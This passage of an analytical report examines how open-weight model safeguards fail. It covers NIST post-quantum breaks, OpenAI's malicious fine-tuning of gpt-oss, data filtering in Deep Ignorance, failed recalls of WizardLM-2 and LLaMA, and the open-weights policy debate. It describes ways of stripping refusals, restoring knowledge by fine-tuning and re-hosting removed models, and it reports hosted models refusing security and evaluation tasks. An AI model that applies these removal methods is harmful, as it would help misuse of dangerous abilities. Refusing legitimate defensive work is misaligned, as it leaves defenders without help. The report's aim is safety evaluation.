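| Of those, chosen by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of those, not chosen | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Bernstein counts a submission as broken if someone has publicly shown that its smallest proposed version is easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key. NIST had set AES-128 as the minimum and estimated that breaking it takes about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations. Unclear cases count as unbroken, so the true failure rates could be much higher.

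The count is also harsh because it covers the original 2017 versions, including some that their designers later repaired, and treats a narrow miss the same as a complete break. One submission, EMBLEM, fell short by an estimated 7 bits, a factor of 128. But narrow misses were not typical, since 20 of the 33 had a demonstrated or very fast attack, and several of these attacks took seconds or minutes.

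The third and fourth rows show that the designs NIST chose failed more often than the ones it passed over. Bernstein, a sharp critic of the agency's process, calculates that a random choice would have done this badly less than 1% of the time. He also gives the main reason to doubt that figure: the failures were not independent. Four of the ten designs fell to the same attack, and two more had been merged into one submission and fell together, so the ten failures amount to about six separate discoveries. Attackers may also have concentrated on the designs NIST had picked. The sample is too small to say much about NIST's judgment, but it shows that expert selection did not guarantee security.

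SIKE was one of the ten. Researchers had been free to attack it since 2017, and one review during the first round had given reasons to think that attacks would be harder than its designers claimed. In 2022, NIST advanced it to the fourth round. A few weeks later, Castryck and Decru broke its smallest current version in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Maino and Martindale independently found a fast attack. No earlier theoretical attack had given people a decade to prepare, as the 2005 paper on SHA-1 had.

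The damage was limited because SIKE was still a candidate. NIST's choice did not force anyone to track down old copies or persuade banks to replace their equipment. Cryptography owes much of its good record to finding most weak designs before the world depends on them. The image defenses retested between 2017 and 2020 failed at a similar stage. By contrast, a safeguard in model weights often gets its first serious public test only after the weights are released.

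Public review takes time, though. Attackers had found 21 of the 33 known breaks by the end of the first round in January 2019, but the other 12 took up to several more years. An earlier competition, which produced the AES cipher, suggests the same. Bernstein cites an estimate, based on 15 of its submissions, that about a third of such designs are publicly broken within a year.

### Messages already recorded and chips already made

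Cryptography also has fixed defenses. The break of SHA-1 mostly threatened signatures, and people can protect themselves against forgeries by no longer accepting signatures that use it. But an eavesdropper can copy encrypted messages today and keep them until a better attack or a quantum computer can decrypt them. Replacing the algorithm protects new messages but not those copies, just as a new version of Glaze can't protect pictures that a forger has already downloaded.

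Whoever sends the messages therefore has to move early. Suppose an organization needs M years to replace its encryption, its messages must stay secret for L years, and an attack will become practical in Q years. The last message sent under the old algorithm goes out in year M and has to stay secret until year M + L. Every message is safe only if

M + L ≤ Q.

A hospital might need 10 years to switch to post-quantum encryption and have records that must stay private for 25. If a quantum computer that can break its current encryption is 20 years away, the hospital is already late, because even a record sent today will become readable five years too soon. Nobody knows when such a computer will arrive, and the change from Triple DES to AES shows that switching can take more than 20 years across a whole economy. These are good reasons to start well before an attack exists.

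For released weights, M has no useful value because the copies in circulation never switch. The condition reduces to L ≤ Q, which means the safeguard has to hold for as long as the ability behind it is dangerous. L can be short for some abilities, for example if defenders fix the software flaws that a model is good at finding, but it could be decades for help with a weapon.

Some devices can't change either. Barker and colleagues give the example of a computer that checks a signature on its own startup software. Nobody can update the public key or the checking program, which are part of the startup code, so the signature scheme has to last as long as the machine. Remote sensors and spacecraft are also hard to reach. For hardware like this, Barker and colleagues recommend the most conservative version of each algorithm, based on an estimate of the security needed over the device's life.

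A conservative choice works because safety margins in cryptography are cheap. Every bit added to a cipher's key doubles the time needed to try all the keys, while the honest user's computer slows down only a little. Hash functions have a similar margin. The 2017 attack needed about 17 bits less work than random search, which was enough to make SHA-1 unsafe. A 256-bit hash function starts at about 2¹²⁸, and if it lost the same 17 bits, a collision would still take 2¹¹¹ computations. (Nothing guarantees that two algorithms weaken at the same rate.)

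Designers also publish their security margins so that others can dispute them. The documentation for Kyber, one of the post-quantum submissions, estimates that breaking its smallest version takes 2¹⁵¹ operations, a margin of 2⁸ over the required 2¹⁴³. It says the estimate could be off by a factor of up to 2¹⁶ in either direction, which is more than the whole margin. Bernstein objects that a later improvement reduces the computation needed for the attacks considered there by a factor of almost 2¹⁰. Readers can't tell from these figures whether Kyber meets its target, but they can see what the experts disagree about.

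Security margins help against attacks that improve gradually. They did not protect SIKE, because the attack exploited the structure of the design, and researchers later broke a larger version in 11 seconds. To guard against that kind of failure, designers can use a hybrid, which combines an established algorithm with a new one and should stay secure if either remains unbroken. A hybrid adds complexity and may require a second migration when the older algorithm is retired.

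The last precaution is to migrate before the old algorithm fails. The standard for secure email added AES in 2004 and made it mandatory in 2010, before the older algorithm had failed. Housley describes a label, "MUST-", for an algorithm that every product must support for now but probably won't have to later. Programmers then know not to build anything long-lived on that algorithm.

### What a model developer could borrow

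Agility does not transfer to released weights, because cryptography and model safeguards protect different people. People who install encryption software want it to work, since it protects them from attackers who lack the key. When someone downloads a model to misuse it, the user is the attacker, and the developer has no key to withhold from them.

Developers of model safeguards could, with some care, adopt cryptography's practice of holding public trials before adoption. A cipher's designers can publish every detail for attack because nobody's secrets depend on it yet. A developer can't do the same with a dangerous model, because publishing it for a trial would release it. But the developer could use the safeguard to hide harmless information in a model, publish that model, and pay people to recover the information. A failure would then do little harm. Success would be weaker evidence than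 in cryptography, because a safeguard that protects harmless facts in a small model may not protect weapons knowledge in a large one. The trial should also last longer than a few weeks, since the first public retest of TAR came after about four months and researchers were still breaking post-quantum candidates after four years.

Developers could also state a safeguard's margin by publishing how much training, data and money the best known attack needs, how uncertain that estimate is, and how far it exceeds the effort the safeguard is meant to withstand. Increasing the margin is harder, because developers have no setting that, like a longer cryptographic key, adds much more work for attackers than for honest users. TAR weakened its model for every user, and attackers still got through with a few extra attempts. Until someone finds such a setting, most of these margins will be small.

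An expiry date can't stop a downloaded file from working. NIST (2022) announced that security products still listing SHA-1 as an approved algorithm after 2030 will move to a historical list, which their makers have a reason to avoid because buyers care about approval. People who strip safeguards from models don't need anyone's approval. A developer could still put a date on its own claim. For example, it could say that it expects a safeguard to withstand a certain amount of effort until the end of 2027, and that anyone assessing the model's risks after that should assume the safeguard is gone. Since the weights will still be in circulation then, the developer would have to decide before release whether the model is acceptable without the safeguard.

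## gpt-oss and Deep Ignorance: judging a release by what an altered copy can do

A developer who expects people to remove a model's refusals can ask how much harm the model could do without them. If the model would add little to what people can do already, it doesn't matter much how long the refusals last. OpenAI relied on this reasoning when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. "Deep Ignorance", a paper from another team that same month, reported an attempt to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start.

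### Building the attacker's version first

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it, a method called malicious fine-tuning. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what an altered copy can do.

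The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. It then trained gpt-oss-120b as this attacker would, using OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. Rewarding compliance reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without lowering the model's score on a test of difficult science questions. The team also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

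OpenAI used the results to assess whether either version reached "High", a level of dangerous ability defined in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged its hosted model o3 to be below that level, so it used o3 for comparison. It also assessed whether gpt-oss would add much to three open-weight models that people could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

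The table shows how the biology version did on OpenAI's four main tests.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference | Above the baseline of about 20% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 1 point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 | Below the consensus answer (80%) |
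| Finding errors in published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below the baseline of 54% |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | Lower | Clearly higher | Below the threshold of 36.4% |

The first row shows why the altered copy is the right thing to test. The released model scored zero on those questions because it refused to answer them, while the fine-tuned one beat the expert baseline. The one-point lead over o3 in the second row is too small to matter. In OpenAI's model card, which covers the final version of gpt-oss rather than the near-final one in the paper, o3 comes first on that test too.

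Fine-tuning for cybersecurity achieved very little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the gain was within the margin of error. Without hints, no model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues estimate that with 367 tries per puzzle, the model would solve 75% of the professional set. They think so many tries might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

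OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached High. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological ability available in open-weight models, without significantly advancing it.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI showed a draft of the method to three outside reviewers: the AI evaluator METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and Daniel Kang. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. For example, it added training data on faulty lab protocols and built a new test from protocols that aren't available online. On SecureBio's own tests, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

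METR (2025) believes that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of METR's urgent recommendations. It considers one only partly addressed, the request for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

This is a serious gap, because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The judgment that o3 was below High, and therefore much of the reassurance about gpt-oss, may have depended heavily on that one test. A reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria as an imperfect measure of real laboratory skill, but OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information. o3 also fell short of the experts on the new TroubleshootingBench, which offers some support for OpenAI's judgment.

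METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR had mentioned differences between the draft and the published paper when discussing the missing criteria, but removed the mention at OpenAI's request. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

### Why the measured ability is a minimum

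Let c(θ, a) be the harmful ability of a copy of the weights θ after alteration a, and let C(θ, t) be the highest value over all the alterations available at time t. As with attack success rates, this maximum can rise after release but never fall. OpenAI tried a limited set of alterations K and found some highest value C_K. Apart from measurement error, then,

C_K ≤ C(θ, 0) ≤ C(θ, t).

If H is the level of ability at which the release becomes unacceptable, the margin is H − C_K. For example, if H is 60 on some scale and the fine-tuned model scores 50, the decision to release remains sound until better methods add 10 points. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate this margin for gpt-oss, because the company hasn't published H.

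Wallace and colleagues list several things that might have raised their result: more varied training data, better software for dividing up tasks, specialist tools, help from other models, and further training on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of these are likely to improve or get cheaper, and people can apply them to the copies of gpt-oss they already have. The assumed attacker also does not cover some cases, such as METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights, which others could develop further.

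Still, OpenAI's test probably came closer to C(θ, 0) than the developers' own tests did for most defenses in the earlier retests. OpenAI wanted a high score, while a developer testing its own refusals has an incentive to get a low one. OpenAI also used its most effective training methods and spent more than most attackers could. Its advantage over attackers shrinks as other people acquire similar methods.

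The threshold H can also move in the defender's favor. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese organization Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, makes the acceptable level of ability depend partly on how well a society can withstand misuse. If companies that make DNA to order have to screen their orders, for instance, the same biological knowledge becomes less dangerous. A released model can therefore become safer even though its safeguard can't become stronger, provided these defenses improve faster than the methods of altering the model.

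The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model. That errs on the side of caution, but small additions can still accumulate across releases. If every developer accepts a release that is 3 points more dangerous than the best model already available, ten such releases raise the level by 30 points, and each developer can truthfully say it added little. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and want developers to consider the absolute level of risk too.

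### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to lower C instead of only measuring it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filter flags documents that contain at least two words from a list that includes "pathogen". The strict version removes every flagged document, which came to about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. In a milder version, a classifier checks the flagged documents from the final phase and puts back those it classifies as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge.

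O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the test used for TAR. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, well above chance, so the researchers dropped those that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version that never shows the model the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

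The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 scientific documents about the filtered subjects, going through the set twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted the fine-tuning, and O'Brien and colleagues put the improvement over safeguards added after training at more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, one of the defenses they used for comparison. TAR and RepNoise had failed against fine-tuning on similarly unrelated data because the knowledge was still in the weights.

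O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, while the attacker that OpenAI imagined could spend a million dollars or more. Anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. The researchers expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, and note that WMDP's developers spent over $200,000 on their documents and questions. That cost would be a real obstacle for one person working alone, but only one attacker has to pay it, because others can download the retrained model, as they already do with copies of Llama with their safeguards removed.

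Filtering means an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge instead of just removing its refusals. A clever new method can make removing refusals almost effortless, because the knowledge is already in the model. Teaching requires finding the material and training the model on it, which becomes easier with better data and more efficient training. C(θ, t) can therefore still rise for a filtered model, though probably more slowly than for one that only refuses.

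### Information supplied at run time

A model can also use facts it never learned if the prompt contains them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this at first. When the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text, every defense they tested failed.

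They reply that a person who can find the right text may not need a model to read it. That is a fair point about simple questions, but a weaker one about long projects, where someone has to know what to look for. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would remain less useful to an attacker even with a search engine. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

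Filtering also may not work as well on larger models. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. This result is compatible with the *Deep Ignorance* findings, because half of a large dataset may be enough to learn from, while *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly everything its filter caught. But larger models may also learn more from each document the filter misses. The *Deep Ignorance* models were small, had no training as chatbots, and were weaker than other open-weight models of their size.

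Filtering seems to work for precise scientific knowledge that appears in few documents, but it has not reliably stopped models from producing toxic text or trying to help with harmful requests, neither of which takes special knowledge. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so removing it could hurt both.

### What other developers report

Few developers publish anything comparable. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models released between January and October 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. The documentation for six families mentioned removing unsafe material from training data, in some cases in no more than three sentences. Only gpt-oss came with tests of deliberately altered copies. No tamper-resistant training or staged release was reported for any of the ten. Developers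 may have done more than they documented, but outsiders can't assess unreported work.

That survey ended before the main releases of 2026, so it can't show whether the developers of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 published such tests. The framework discusses only one 2026 release in detail, Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Its account mentions safety evaluations, but not whether anyone fine-tuned the model to cause harm.

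### Safety margins and staged release

The framework recommends that developers treat worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before publishing weights. It also recommends lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a hosted model's provider can still restrict access and respond to misuse. In the notation above, this means choosing a smaller H, which requires a lower measured ability. The framework doesn't specify how much lower, so each developer must judge the size of the safety margin.

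It sorts models into three zones. A model is green, and suitable for full release, only if the original and its likely altered versions, including uncensored ones, pose a broadly acceptable risk. The developer restricts the release of a yellow model or releases it gradually, and suspends the release of a red one. If a model turns out to be red after publication, only hosting sites and others can still take measures.

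The framework suggests lighter checks for models well below the best hosted ones and heavier checks for those that match or exceed them, which fits poorly with its other recommendations. This saves effort while the best hosted models are fairly harmless, but once they are dangerous, a model well behind them can be dangerous too. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

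In a staged release, the developer first gives access to a small group, then to more people, and publishes the weights last. Until the weights are published, the developer can still change the safeguards or stop the release. Casper and colleagues describe several technical ways to stage access. A developer can keep some layers of the model on its own server while users run the rest, although attackers might reconstruct the missing layers and the constant communication slows the model down. The developer can also let outsiders fine-tune a hosted copy, preferably without restricting the training data, to see realistic misuse while there is still time to respond.

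Staging therefore enlarges K, the set of attacks tried before the weights become permanent. It can't add attacks that nobody has invented yet, and anyone who already has a good attack and wants to use it has a strong reason to wait for the final stage.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in this way, letting selected security partners test it first, then widening access through an API, and finally publishing the weights. Within weeks, the startup Abliteration was selling a version without refusals. The early stages may well have helped the security partners prepare for the model's abilities, but they did not keep its refusals in place.

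## WizardLM-2 and after: what can still be done once a model is out

In April 2024 a Microsoft research group published a language model called WizardLM-2 and tried to withdraw it within hours. The group had skipped a test that Microsoft requires before any release, though nobody had found anything wrong with the model. By the time the group noticed the omission, other people had copies. Meta had also failed to contain a leaked model a year earlier. Developers, hosting sites and governments still have other options after a release, but few of these affect a determined person who already has the file.

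### Two attempts at recall

Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), which relays a report by The Information, describes the rule the group had missed. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board has to approve each model before publication, and it tests whether the model will carry out harmful tasks such as creating violent or disturbing content. In an apology that Android Authority reprinted, the researchers, who worked for Microsoft Research Asia, wrote that they hadn't released a model for months, didn't know the new process, and were hurrying to complete the "toxicity testing" they had missed.

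Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 from GitHub and Hugging Face, but several people had already downloaded it and soon reposted it on both sites. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, the model is now effectively impossible to remove from the internet.

A few hours are enough to make a recall fail, because only one person has to repost the file. If n people have a copy and each independently reposts it with probability p, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, a recall has about a 37% chance of working when 100 people have the file, and about 0.004% when 1,000 do. Deleting the model probably raises p. OctoAI, a company that ran AI models for customers, described a surge of interest in WizardLM-2 from people who assumed that a withdrawn model must be toxic.

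OctoAI had put the model online almost as quickly as Microsoft withdrew it, and kept it there. It also had a partner, Vijil, run a toxicity test with 9,900 prompts. WizardLM-2 passed 98.33% on average, compared with 89.46% for the model it was built on. OctoAI's table gives a third model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an overall score of 92.93%, but its nine category scores average about 98.5%, so WizardLM-2 was probably no better than an ordinary chat model of the time. OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, and only 50 of the prompts were adversarial attacks. Still, the test suggests that the copies still in circulation were fairly harmless as released. Microsoft was lucky, because it would have had no better way to recall a dangerous model.

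In early 2023, Meta meant to give its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but the full model was online within days. Vice reported at the time that Meta seemed to be filing takedown requests to control the spread. That June, two US senators complained in a letter to Meta that the model had become "available to anyone, anywhere in the world" (quoted in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023).

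One of these requests was a March 2023 copyright notice in which Meta (2023) asked GitHub to cut off access to a repository called llama-dl. Meta added that all or most of the repository's forks, the copies other users had made in their own accounts, infringed to the same extent. GitHub removed the material. Ten days after the notice, someone filed a counter-notice denying that the material infringed any copyright.

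Meta has to find a copy before it can send this kind of notice, and the notice works only on sites subject to copyright law. Neither company's recall removed copies already on people's own disks, although both made the models a little harder for other people to find.

### What hosting sites can remove

Hosting sites can act without a complaint from the developer. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, records that Hugging Face can remove content, disable access to it, and suspend or close the uploader's account. Before uploading a model, users must also take steps to minimize the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material.

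Removing a model from a hosting site ends downloads there, but people who already have it can keep using it, and copies may remain elsewhere. After Hugging Face disabled five malicious collections of models, one of the files was still available through Ollama's online library. A host also has to decide what to remove, and a model advertised for crime is much easier to judge than one that would help with crime if asked. In July 2026, Hugging Face was hosting thousands of models stripped of their safeguards, and presumably most were not advertised for crime.

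The best evidence of what mass removal achieves comes from image generators. Civitai, another site for sharing models, came under pressure from payment processors and banned models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that it then deleted at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai had given uploaders short notice, and that users organized on a chat server to save the models. They moved over 5,000 to Hugging Face, partly with software that uploads in batches.

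The copies have names such as "Test model", so nobody can find them by searching for a celebrity's name. A separate website matches each one to its old name, its old address or its hash. A host could use the same hashes to block exact copies, but any change to a file changes its hash. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Its policy bans sexual content made without consent, but does not explicitly ban models of real people.

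The re-uploads that 404 Media found amount to at most about 10% of what Civitai had deleted. Some of the rest may be on other sites or private computers, but keeping most of the material off the main sites still helps, especially the women whose likenesses were in it. Removal mostly affects people who would have come across a model while browsing. It does little against people who already have the file or are determined enough to look it up in the index.

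Advance notice also helped the archivists. A site that deletes models before explaining why gives them less time, but it is less fair to people who uploaded something harmless. Civitai's ban, for example, also covered two models of Vladimir Putin, which somebody might want for satire. WizardLM-2 survived even though it was removed without notice, but it was one new, widely advertised model, and fifty thousand obscure ones would have been harder to save in an afternoon.

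### Licenses, filters and newer models

Most developers attach a license to their weights, and some licenses forbid harmful uses. ConductAtlas notes that the Llama 3 license lets Meta terminate the agreement over any breach and require the user to immediately delete all Llama materials. In May 2026, Meta sent a legal notice to the project behind Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's program for stripping refusals from models. According to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, the project removed its altered Llama models from every repository it controlled.

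So a legal notice can get results quickly from people with a public name, but this one covered only the project's own repositories. Much of the supply of stripped models consists of compressed copies made by other people. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of the project's statement, reports that the project also set up a mirror in Germany and was working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any one provider. Both accounts are thin and apparently rest on the project's own version of events. If they are right, the notice got some models removed but also gave the project a reason to prepare for another one.

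License terms are harder to enforce when the user is beyond the developer's reach. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a policy report on open-weight models, cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the license expressly prohibited. It concludes that access to the weights matters more than the legal terms. The threat of a breach-of-contract claim is also unlikely to deter someone who already risks prison for fraud.

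Many people use an open-weight model without downloading it, because a company runs it for them, as OctoAI did with WizardLM-2. That company can run and update filters just as the provider of a hosted model does. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes one recent such filter, Mistral's Shieldstral, a small classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral claims it does as well as models seven times its size.

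The share of users such filters cover depends on how hard the model is to run. If it needs a rack of expensive processors, most people will rent access, and filters at a few companies may cover nearly everyone. If it runs on a laptop, the filters cover only people who choose not to run it themselves. In either case, a determined person with a copy and a suitable computer can avoid the filters. Anyone without the computer can look for a company that sells access to a model with its safeguards removed. At least two companies sold such access in 2026.

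A developer can also try to make an old model irrelevant by publishing a better one with better safeguards. Users do switch to newer models. Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were general-purpose advanced models less than a year old. Sometimes a hosting service can make the switch for its users. OctoAI listed WizardLM-2 under the vague name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to keep replacing the model behind that name with the best version available. Mistral, which had made the underlying model, released its own official chat version within days, so a customer's program could go from a withdrawn model to an approved one with no change to its code.

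Releasing a successor draws people away from the old model if they want a good model and don't much care which. An attacker will switch only if the successor is more capable and its safeguards are just as easy to remove, and that switch leaves everyone else worse off. GLM-5.3 may have been such a successor. A startup soon sold a version with the safeguards removed.

### Repairing the targets

None of these measures changes what a person with a copy can do with it. Defenders can instead protect what that person might attack. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, an attacker can use it against a hospital only while the hospital's software has flaws the model can find. Fixing those flaws protects the hospital against every copy of the model, whether or not its safeguards have been stripped, including copies nobody knows about.

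Anthropic is trying to do this early with Project Glasswing, which gives organizations that maintain important software access to a restricted model so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Open-weight models can do some of this work too. The Next Web mentions Antares, a set of models from Cisco that anyone can download and use to search code for vulnerabilities.

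In biology, the obvious place to intervene is the supply of materials. Someone following a model's advice may still have to order DNA from a company, which can check who is placing the order and what it is for. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece for the news site Transformer, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for more rigorous screening of such orders and stronger security standards for power grids and nuclear facilities. They also want organizations that already monitor particular dangers to work with AI security institutes. For example, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a scientific board that reviews how new technologies affect chemical weapons treaties. Its experts could tell evaluators what to test for, and would learn sooner about new abilities in models.

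Screening buyers can work even against a determined person who has a copy of the model, but only if that person needs to buy something and the sellers take part. It does not help against harms that need no supplier and exploit no flaw that someone could fix, such as scam calls or sexual images of real people.

### How much time the lag gives

The best hosted models usually gain a dangerous ability before the best open-weight ones do, which gives defenders some of the time they need for hardening. Until an open-weight model catches up, the hosted model's provider can refuse harmful requests and close accounts, while defenders use the same ability to make repairs.

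In a 2024 study cited by Özcan and colleagues, the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and expected it to shrink. By 2026 GLM-5.2 trailed two hosted models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by a few months in cybersecurity and biology, according to an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI that The Next Web describes. The cybersecurity comparison with Opus 4.7 must be rough, because that model refused so many tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks and none of the biology tasks with both harmful and harmless uses, so an attacker would hardly need to remove its safeguards for these purposes.

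Whether a few months are enough depends on how quickly people install repairs. Suppose that a hosted model finds a flaw, the software's maker publishes a repair at once, and half of the computers that still need it get it every h months. If an open-weight model can find the same flaw G months later, the share of computers still exposed by then is

2^(−G/h).

The table uses three months for "a few months" and the two ends of Epoch's range. The repair speeds are only illustrations.

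| Time for half the remaining computers to get the repair | Exposed after 3 months | After 5 months | After 22 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13% | 3% | Practically none |
| 6 months | 71% | 56% | 8% |
| 24 months | 92% | 87% | 53% |

Even a short lag is valuable for software that updates itself, such as a web browser. Most equipment that people rarely update is still exposed when the open-weight model arrives, and a few extra months make little difference. The formula depends only on the ratio G/h, so making repairs twice as fast helps as much as doubling the lag. Faster repairs are probably the better option, because any developer can end the lag by publishing a strong enough model.

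The calculation is optimistic because a published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can attack anyone who hasn't installed it without waiting for a better model. It is also too pessimistic when a project gives defenders access before a hosted model's public release, because the lag is usually measured from that release and the early access adds to G. If half the remaining unrepaired computers are repaired every six months, increasing G from five months to seven would reduce the exposed share from 56% to 45%.

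### Openness as a defense

Supporters of open weights argue that publishing models helps harden targets, because defenders get them too. On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", asking US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026) counted 25 signatories at launch, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The list passed 270 within two weeks, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. OpenAI soon signed, but Anthropic did not.

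According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the letter's signatories accept that developers cannot control released weights and that altered versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that a broad community of researchers can examine open models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards.

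Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia, for instance, sells the chips that open models run on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He proposed tighter export controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models whether or not their weights are public. AI Central points out that these proposals suit Anthropic's business too. Both positions should therefore be judged on their arguments.

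The signatories' best example had occurred less than two weeks earlier, when a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Hosted models refused to analyze the attack, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped it reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of days, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure*. The analysis didn't send the attackers' data or the company's credentials outside its systems. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one, according to The Hacker News' *World's Largest AI Model Repository Hugging Face Breached by Autonomous AI Agent* (2026).

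The episode is weaker evidence for the general policy, because Hugging Face is an AI company with the staff and hardware to set up and use a large model over a weekend. The model helped investigate a break-in that the company's own monitoring had already detected, and the remedies were ordinary, such as replacing credentials and rebuilding machines. The episode also doesn't show that open weights helped the attacker, since The Next Web attributes the breach to OpenAI. GLM-5.2 was useful because it doesn't refuse requests about real attacks, which is also what worries its critics.

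The argument about outside researchers is partly right. Qi and colleagues could retest TAR because its weights were public, and TAR's reputation would have lasted longer if they hadn't been. But closed models also get some outside scrutiny. According to The Next Web, researchers at Far.ai, a nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two hosted models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those companies can respond by patching the hosted model for every user, whereas developers who learn of a flaw in released weights can mostly just use that knowledge to improve the next release.

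Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because, he says, a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The table above partly supports both. Delangue is describing defenders who can install a repair almost as soon as somebody finds it, so a shared discovery does stop many attacks on them. Papadatos is describing organizations in the bottom row, which may have no one to run a model and can't switch off their equipment whenever a repair appears. They can download the same published weights as a ransomware crew, but unlike the crew, they aren't ready to use them.

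The balance also depends on the ability in question. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, because whoever finds a flaw can often repair it. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen is much less useful to defenders, because protecting people from a disease takes far longer than patching software. Openness is therefore a poor defense against dangers that take years to prepare for, though it is a plausible one for software that somebody maintains.

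## Can tests against known attacks support confidence about future ones?

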